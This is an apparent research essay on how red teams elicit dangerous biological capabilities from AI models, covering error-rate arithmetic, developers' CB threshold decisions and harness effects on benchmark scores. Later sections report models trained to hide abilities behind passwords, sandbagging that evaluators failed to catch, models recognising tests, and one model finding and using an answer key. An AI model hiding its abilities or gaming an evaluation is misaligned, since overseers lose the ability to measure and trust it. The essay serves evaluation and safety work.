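If p is the starting probability, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability becomes pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)) after a no and p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f) after a yes.

Whether these differences matter depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the developer considers releasing a dangerous model without safeguards ten times as bad as adding safeguards to a harmless one. It should then add safeguards whenever the chance that the model has the dangerous ability is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the chance is 30% before testing, it would add them without a test, and a positive result would only confirm that decision. A negative result from the scientists or the specialists alone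 wouldn't change it, because the chance would still be above 9%. Only a negative result from the pair would bring the chance below 9% and change what the developer does.

Pairing the two groups can work better than collecting a separate report from each, because the specialist reworks the scientist's failures and the scientist checks the specialist's successes. If the groups reported separately and their errors were independent, a developer that acted on an alarm from either group would get false alarms on about a third of harmless models. A developer that waited for both groups to agree would miss the ability 68% of the time.

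### The missing measurements

Nobody has measured any of the seven inputs, which are the starting probability and the two error rates for each of the three teams. RAND's exercise and OpenAI's 2024 study measured how well people planned or answered questions, not how often a team reached the wrong conclusion about a model.

Researchers could estimate the miss rate for each kind of team by having teams test models that the researchers know have a harmless stand-in ability, including some trained to reveal it only in response to a password. To estimate the false alarm rate, they would also need to include models without the ability. Measuring a 20% miss rate to within about 10 percentage points would take roughly 60 tests of models with the ability for each kind of team.

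The example also assumes that the pair has the lower of the two error rates in each column. Real pairs may do worse, for instance if one member defers to the other for sounding more confident. If a pair had a 40% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, its no would be wrong 16% of the time, and its yes would be right 72% of the time, slightly less often than the scientists' yes.

The starting probability matters even more, and it presumably rises as models improve. If it were 70%, a negative result from the scientists would still leave a 60% chance that the model has the ability, and one from the original pair would leave a 33% chance. To bring the chance below 9%, a team with the same false-alarm rate would have to miss the ability no more than about 4% of the time. Ruling out the ability can therefore become much harder even when the testers are as good as before.

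### From little uplift to precaution

In 2024, Peppin and colleagues concluded from the published evidence that the language models then available did not pose an immediate biological risk. They cited a US national commission on biotechnology, which had said in January 2024 that such models didn't significantly increase the risk because they added nothing to what was on the internet. Anthropic had reported a "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model, but Peppin and colleagues found it unclear whether this was statistically significant.

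Peppin and colleagues' comparison of the early studies lists the sample sizes, the testers' expertise and whether each study had an internet-only group, but not how the testers elicited the models or how much they could have missed. Several negative results from teams with high miss rates are weaker evidence than they seem, especially if the teams all miss for the same reason. A stronger team might still have found little, because the models were much weaker than today's. Peppin and colleagues also argued that an attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information, and this argument doesn't depend on elicitation.

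In 2025, developers began to treat uncertainty as a reason for safeguards. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 covers uplift trials, expert red teaming and automated biology tests. The company could not rule out that the model would provide the kind of uplift that calls for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft, so it released Opus 4 with those protections. Two months later, OpenAI took the same approach and treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology.

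A different team would probably not have changed either decision. Neither company needed a positive result to apply safeguards, so a team that found more would only have confirmed the precaution. To overturn it, a team would have had to find nothing and also persuade the company that it would rarely miss anything. The many tests listed for Opus 4 don't establish a low miss rate. OpenAI didn't say who had elicited ChatGPT agent's capabilities, and it applied the safeguards even though Signature Science's experts had found no significant uplift.

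Precaution makes weak testing less dangerous, but it settles the question for only one threshold, and the same question then arises about the next. James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that Anthropic was already unsure in February 2026 whether Claude Opus 4.6 could help state programmes with moderate resources. The company warned that it might soon be difficult or impossible to clearly rule out the next level of capability.

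### Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic had to make that judgement about Claude Mythos 5. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known kinds of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new kind.

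Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and concluded that it fell short of CB-2, though it said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on a novel biological weapon and materially increase their chances of success.

Anthropic's account describes who elicited the model in unusual detail. In one exercise, the company paired each of six biologists with a dedicated language-model expert and gave each pair 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all the specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

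Anthropic called this the strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached CB-2, because it suggested that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Six pairs are too few to be sure of that. If all six had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places 20% of the time by chance. The result is consistent with no difference between the groups, but also with a moderate advantage for specialists that chance hid in this trial.

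Every biologist in the exercise was paired with a language-model expert, so the results can't show what the experts added. If the biologists had used Mythos 5 alone, the generalists might have done worse, and Anthropic might have lost its strongest warning. Anthropic would have made the same decision, but with too much confidence.

A better team might have moved the conclusion towards higher risk. Anthropic said no mainly because the model was poor at coming up with new ideas and showed poor strategic judgement. For example, it would carry out a plan despite having noticed flaws in it. In the chemical tests, red teamers found that the model had difficulty going beyond published work "without specialized prompting", which suggests that some of its weakness in ideas was due to under-elicitation. Anthropic also expected better prompts and scaffolds to reduce two other common failures, invented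 citations and forgotten constraints.

Prompting alone seems less likely to fix the poor judgement, although a scientist working with the model could catch some of its mistakes. Five other teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models, tried to plan a biological attack on paper. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but all their plans had critical gaps. A different team could plausibly have changed such a close decision, but we can't tell from Anthropic's results how likely that was.

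The wording of the threshold may have mattered as much as the team. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's assessment of the earlier model Mythos Preview, defines CB-2 differently. Under that definition, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to its policy.

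Materially increasing an expert team's chances sounds closer to significantly helping the team than to replacing a rare expert. But the earlier definition also required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19, so Mythos 5 would not necessarily have met it.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but it still added filters to restrict advanced biology research in Claude Fable 5, the public version of the same model. It planned to give only vetted users access to Mythos 5's full biological abilities. A red team whose findings led Anthropic to the opposite conclusion about CB-2 might therefore have changed the safeguards less than you would expect.

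### Claude models since Mythos 5

Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2 in July. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, which it said it held "with some uncertainty".

*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, agreed that Mythos 5.1 had probably not reached CB-2. But its reviewers thought the decision might rest on the opinions of fewer than ten experts, with only three judging how much the model helps with chemical weapons. They were also concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks.

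The reviewers suspected under-elicitation in one automated test, in which the model analysed and designed RNA sequences. People had two to three hours for the task, while the model had a budget of one million tokens, which would have cost a customer $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources.

Anthropic's results for Mythos 5 on the same task give this concern some support. The model did better on nearly every measure when Anthropic gave it twice as many tokens, far more time and reports of earlier attempts. Anthropic changed all three at once, so the extra tokens may not explain the improvement. Mythos 5 had also matched leading human candidates on the smaller budget, and the verdict depended mainly on ideas and judgement. Raising the token limit would therefore have been worthwhile, but it probably wouldn't have changed the conclusion. An elicitation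 specialist could have spotted the problem with the token limit without knowing any biology, and adding more scientists to the panel would not have fixed it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, places the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. The executive summary bases this decision on Opus 5.5 differing only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and not having improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold. The summary doesn't describe who elicited Opus 5.5 or how.

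Comparing models can work even when a team under-elicits both to the same degree, because the team can still correctly tell that neither is much better than the other. But the comparison also carries over any mistake in the earlier judgement. If a stronger team had shown that Mythos 5.1 was above the threshold, the case for clearing Opus 5.5 would have failed too.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), UK AISI, METR and a company called Frontier Design tested the underlying model before its release. Frontier Design had run the crop-disease exercise in June, but the article doesn't say which of the three examined biology this time.

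Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Zvi agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which quotes parts of the system card. In a new exercise, graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The best overall report came from a team of experts on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, so domain knowledge evidently still helped.

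The teams also had significant trouble with the software around the model, and Anthropic said these problems didn't necessarily reflect the model's ability. An elicitation specialist would normally try to fix them before anyone counted the score. Better software might have raised the scores, but nobody can tell whether it would have changed the decision because, as Zvi complains, Anthropic didn't make clear what result would have crossed the threshold.

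### Does a paired team overstate the risk?

A paired team could make a model look more dangerous than it would be in the hands of a typical attacker. Few people planning an attack have a biologist, an elicitation specialist and a helpful-only model. If the developer is mainly worried about a lone amateur, the pair's best result may include help from the model that the amateur would never get.

Anthropic used a version of this argument to support its decision on Mythos 5. In its experience, getting the most scientific work out of a model still takes substantial expertise in both science and language models, and often several rounds of work. Without these, the model's performance fell quickly, and the company doubted that ordinary users would match the test results. This is a developer's experience, not a controlled comparison, but it supports using pairs to test a model's maximum ability and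 also gives a reason to discount what they find.

In Amazon's study of non-experts, Gupta and colleagues found that plans written with the model's help sometimes earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction. However, the researchers could confirm a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. A red team that looked only for expert-level instructions would have raised an alarm in areas where these users had not clearly benefited.

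Overstating the risk can also lead to safeguards that block legitimate research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Help Net Security reports a further drop of about 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Broad filters caused the unnecessary blocks, not a red team's mistake, but they show how overly strict safeguards hinder legitimate biologists.

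The numerical example helps show where the objection is right. Suppose the question is now whether the model could help a novice. The pair will report some abilities that only an expert could use, so its false-alarm rate might rise from 5% to 25%. It would also seldom overlook anything a novice could find, so its miss rate might fall from 20% to 10%. With the same 30% starting probability, a yes from the pair is right only 61% of the time, down from 87%, while a no is wrong 5% of the time, down from 8%.

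The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt a pair's finding that a model would give novices dangerous help, but it makes a finding that the model wouldn't more reassuring. Ruling out a risk requires a team at least as good as the attackers, as in Redwood Research's human-bounding elicitation. If a pair with every advantage can't get dangerous help from a model, an amateur working under worse conditions probably can't either.

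Elicitation methods also spread, and a scaffold that a specialist may need weeks to build can be copied by somebody else in minutes. A biologist's judgement takes years to acquire, so a trained biologist could catch up with a paired team much faster than a novice could. As James Zhang points out, a developer can't take back model weights it has published, so it has to allow for methods that don't exist yet.

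Some attackers may also have both skills already. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. This suggests that developers can't assume everyone of concern is an amateur, though it doesn't mean the scientists intended to build a weapon or were skilled at elicitation.

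Anthropic's argument about ordinary users is stronger for CB-1 than for CB-2. CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, concerns a well-resourced team, such as a government programme, which could hire both scientists and language-model experts. In its own exercise, Anthropic paired each biologist with a language-model expert.

### Matching the team to a stated attacker

Some of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions, so they can reach different conclusions about the same model and both be right. One person wants to know the most that anyone could get from the model, while another wants to know what a particular kind of attacker would get.

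James Zhang argues that developers often fail to define the attacker and should do so before testing, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. He proposes describing attackers by their technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Skill at elicitation would presumably count as technical sophistication, but it deserves to be listed separately.

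Gupta and colleagues studied one kind of attacker. Participants in the biology part had to have passed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. This deliberately excluded both complete beginners and people with more training. The finding of no material uplift in biology is therefore weak evidence about a graduate microbiologist, and even weaker evidence about one working with an elicitation specialist.

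The table shows which team would suit three kinds of attacker, and how to read a paired team's result for each.

| Stated attacker | Matching team | If a pair finds dangerous help | If a pair finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with some science | Students with a short introduction to the model | Test whether novices can get and use it | Strong reassurance |
| Trained biologist with little elicitation skill | Biologists working alone | Check how much depended on the specialist | Fairly strong reassurance |
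| Well-resourced group with both skills | Paired team with ample time and computing power | Direct evidence of risk | Reassurance only if the pair is at least as capable as the group |

A team that begins with an unaided pass can answer two of these questions in one test. In the earlier example with 40 tasks, a developer worried about biologists who rarely use language models would start from the unaided score of 30%, and a developer worried about attackers with both skills would start from the final 45%.

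Naming the attacker leaves some questions about risk open. No developer can recruit a team that matches a government weapons programme, and novices might have much better tools next year. Developers also have to decide which attackers to plan for. Two developers could agree on how much a model helped novices and pairs, yet disagree about how much weight to give the rare person with both scientific and elicitation skills. That weight depends on how many such people want a biological or chemical weapon and how much harm one of them could do, and no test of the model can measure either.

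## Does the pairing still matter now that models are easier to use?

Much of the evidence for pairing comes from models that were hard to use, such as the early GPT-4 that Nathan Labenz thought his fellow testers had underrated. Current models answer plain questions well, and a biologist who uses one every day probably learns much of what a specialist could have taught them in 2022.

AI agents can also do some of the eliciting themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's flagship model, when it played puzzle games with somewhere to run code, wrote its own search programs and planners for each game. A programmer might once have had to build these. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a study of AI assistants, hypothesizes more generally that elicitation matters less when the model is more capable. If so, a developer might do better to hire another biologist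 instead of an elicitation specialist.

The objection is mostly right about writing prompts. It is much weaker for the parts of elicitation that happen outside the chat window.

### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals a model has to work out by playing. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

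With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's private reasoning between requests and used compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that it can continue.

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. The table compares the harnesses at the same setting.

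| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The gap narrowed as reasoning effort increased, which gives the objection some support, but it was still 36 points at the maximum setting. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning switched off, well above its best Standard score.

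OpenAI had noticed the problem in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest messages when the record grew too long. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score to 38.3%. Before finding the cause, OpenAI's staff had read some of the attempts and thought the model "didn't appear too bright". A biologist who read a similar transcript from a long planning task could easily have concluded that the model understood biology poorly.

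OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra show the same pattern. ARC Prize still uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms.

Ordinary users probably would not have run into this problem, because ChatGPT already uses both settings, but engineers connecting the model to generic test software could have. A scientist using ChatGPT could therefore have seen more of the model's ability than a programmer using badly chosen test software, which supports the objection. For the same reason, a red team that builds its own software has reason to include someone who knows what that software discards.

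Mixing up harnesses can also distort comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the lower score came from the Standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, had made the same comparison itself. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%. A developer that made this error in biology could mistake a change of software for a jump in the model's ability.

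None of this shows how large the elicitation gap is in biology. The games reward learning from many earlier moves, so a model does much worse when it loses the record of them. A model can often answer a single question about a failed experiment from what it learned in training, with little need to remember earlier turns. Losing that record would probably do more harm in long, multi-step biology tasks. ARC Prize also points out that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. The scores show that a very capable model can still have a large elicitation gap, but a biology team would have to measure the gap on its own tasks.

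### Biology agents with tools

The most useful study would run one model on the same biology tasks with and without tools. The *BioVeil MATRIX* comparison comes fairly close but used multiple-choice questions. Two larger studies from 2026 gave tools to every agent, so they can't show how much the tools added, but they show how agents fail when they have the right tools.

Lee and colleagues at RAND tested whether agents built on seven leading models could operate two specialised biology programs, one for prediction and one for protein design, from a single prompt with no further human help. Agents that attempted the tasks often took a sensible approach but failed because of one mistake. Some produced a protein sequence of the wrong length because they had overlooked gaps in a data file. Grok 4.3 often gave up on the design program after finding that its computer had no graphics processor,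 even though its instructions said it didn't need one.

Lee and colleagues also varied how much biological information the prompt contained, to imitate users with different levels of expertise. More detail did not consistently improve results, as it should have if scientific knowledge were enough to elicit a model well. It helped with a harmless fluorescent protein, but with a viral protein, agents did noticeably worse as the prompts became more detailed, perhaps because the details distracted them from a second data source they needed. In the prediction task, extra information made no consistent difference.

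Lee and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves instead of recruiting biologists, and refusals by the strongest models make the result for the viral protein less certain. They still concluded that people with deep biological knowledge may find it hard to predict what information an agent needs. An elicitation specialist might not predict it either, but would be more likely to try several versions of the prompt and read the transcripts to see what went wrong.

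Some of the failures took very little skill to fix. Lee and colleagues thought that a careful person who checked the agent's work and asked follow-up questions might have prevented many of them, even without knowing the program. A laboratory experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this. They had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write code for a robot that assembles DNA. A human assistant ran the code and, when it failed, sent the error message to the model, which consistently fixed the error in one try. All three experiments succeeded.

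The model had done worse in a computer simulation of the same kind of task, although it had software for checking its code. Liu and colleagues suspected that it didn't always use that software thoroughly. If so, the simulation understated the model's ability because nobody made it check its work. Almost anyone could have told it to do so, and agents may soon check their work reliably without being told.

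### Models that hide an ability

So far, the models have attempted the task. A model that withholds an ability is harder to test, and better prompting may not reveal the ability.

In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to show certain abilities only when given a password, using ordinary training for some models and a method that was harder to undo for others. On multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, prompting recovered the hidden knowledge without the password. On open-ended programming tasks, prompting failed on the models trained with the second method, and only further training recovered the ability. A biology red team that relied on multiple-choice questions could therefore conclude too quickly that good prompts are enough.

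*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the problem more realistic by asking a team of evaluators to find which models had concealed abilities. Researchers from UK AISI, Anthropic and the safety organisation FAR.AI prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests despite being able to do better. The evaluators spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the two with a concealed ability and wrongly flagging the other three.

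Training was much better at recovering the ability. After fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task, both underperforming models performed at their full level. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Even with another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the evaluators classified only two of the five correctly.

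For a capability test, recovering the ability matters more than proving that the model hid it. The method also uses both members of a pair, since a specialist has to carry out the fine-tuning and, in biology, a scientist would often have to write or check the correct demonstration. Taylor and colleagues used demonstrations from a stronger AI model, which may not be available when the model under test is already the strongest.

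A scientist with only a chat window could not do any of this, and may not be able to tell from the answers that a model is underperforming. The models that were hardest to catch had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so a biologist would have thought they simply lacked the knowledge. A specialist with the same limited access would probably have done little better, so adding one to the team helps only if the developer also provides deeper access.

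Researchers built these models to hide their abilities, so this is only indirect evidence about ordinary models, and the hiding may have been easier to undo than a strategy the model developed itself. However, Taylor and colleagues warn that developers could accidentally cause hidden underperformance, for example with training that removes open refusals but leaves subtler ones in place. A helpful-only model might then answer every question but still perform below its ability. In their study, training against refusals didn't recover the hidden abilities, although it had worked on programming tasks in *The Elicitation Game*.

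### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether 746 transcripts came from tests or real use. For a randomly chosen pair of one test transcript and one real transcript, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

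Measuring this ability also took some elicitation, because the wording of a question still mattered even with leading models in 2026. Questions that worked well with one model could do little better than chance with another, and using the same questions for every model understated some models' scores on this measure by up to 8 percentage points. Li and colleagues therefore chose a separate set of questions for each model.

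Recognising a test when asked is different from acting on it, and the evidence about behaviour is mixed:

- *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, found signs of suspicion in 19% of single-turn runs and 6% of longer ones, among runs on hazardous tasks with visible reasoning. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Overall, though, suspicion didn't seem to affect outcomes systematically.
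- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same after stating that they were being tested. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.
- *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recounts how Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was taking a particular test of web research, found the answer key and used it. In that case, recognising the test made the score too high.

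Most of this research concerns how safely models behave, not how much biology they can do. In a biology test, the most likely effect is that a model answers more cautiously when a question looks like part of an evaluation, which would make it seem less capable or less willing to help. Lee and colleagues warned that their tasks contained clues that could reveal to a model that it was being tested, but they couldn't say whether this would raise or lower the scores.

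A scientist reading the answers can't see this. Many products hide the model's reasoning or show only a summary, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *SayDo* reports no sign of suspicion in Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning summaries, but the model may still have suspected a test. A specialist could compare results across many versions of a task that differ only in how much they resemble a test. With access to the model's internals, they could also try to suppress its recognition of the test.

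The scientist can still make the test more realistic. A biologist's account of a real experiment, with its messy data and half-explained problems, probably looks less like a benchmark than anything an elicitation specialist would invent.

### Automated red teaming with ARES

Software can now take over some of the specialist's more repetitive work. *Beyond manual red teaming* (Clarke, 2026) describes ARES, a system that the AI company Faculty built with SecureBio to test models for biological misuse. Experts sometimes have as little as ten hours to explore a whole area of misuse, which is enough to follow only a few lines of questioning. ARES generates and scores large numbers of conversations so that an expert can choose which to read and continue any of them by hand.

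Seven SecureBio experts tested two openly available models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B, each using ARES in one session and an ordinary chat window in another. ARES produced hundreds of conversations across their sessions, while the median chat-window session produced five. The experts generally rated the models as riskier when they used ARES, though not every difference was statistically significant. The most consistent increase was in the models' apparent willingness to help with harmful aims.

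Clarke, who leads AI safety at the company that makes ARES, cautions that seven people are a small sample. A simple explanation for the higher ratings is that someone who sees hundreds of conversations is more likely to come across an extreme one. The finding still stands, since a determined attacker could also try hundreds of times, but it is stronger evidence for the value of many attempts than for the quality of each one. The experts still found manual conversation better for creative or finely detailed questions.

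The system also produces more conversations than a scientist can read. At five minutes each, 200 conversations would take nearly 17 hours. Experts therefore have to use the automated scores to decide what to read, and they had mixed confidence in those scores. If answers that merely sound dangerous score highly, the scientist will read the wrong conversations and may never see the worst ones.

James Zhang notes that automated tests cover a broad range of cases but capture the back-and-forth of real misuse poorly. ARES partly addresses this by holding longer conversations. However, the trial compared it with a chat window, not a human specialist, and it is still unclear whether ARES works on models with stronger safeguards.

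### What has become routine and what has become harder

Wording a question clearly, asking a model to reason in steps and running it many times no longer take much special skill. Some of the sorting is also automatic. *BioSecBench-Refusal* uses software to separate blocked requests and technical errors from genuine attempts before anyone grades the answers. In an ordinary conversation with a cooperative model, a biologist who uses such models every day may now do nearly as well alone as with a specialist. This may not hold for people without scientific training, since novices using models in the February 2026 study still did worse on some biology tests than a model working alone.

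Getting a model to attempt a sensitive task has often become harder. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 refused nothing, but the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at the most sensitive of the three tasks. The researchers had worded that task to hide its purpose, but the newer models detected it. Lee and colleagues likewise couldn't adequately test Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on their prediction task, although they expected both to be among the strongest models. Better prompts are a poor solution when a developer could supply a helpful-only model, so much of the difficulty for outside teams is now getting access to one.

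The remaining technical work is also less visible to a scientist. Someone has to check what the harness discards, fine-tune the model in case it is withholding an ability, and find out whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. A specialist may therefore spend less time helping the biologist with prompts during a session and more time preparing the model beforehand.

How much the pairing matters depends on what the test finds. If a biologist working alone gets dangerous and accurate help from a model, the developer doesn't need a specialist to confirm that the model can provide it. As models become easier to use, more tests should end this way. The specialist matters most when the biologist finds nothing, because the developer then has to decide whether the model lacks the ability or the test missed it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research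 Priorities* (2026), current tests are generally not yet good enough to rule out a harmful capability.
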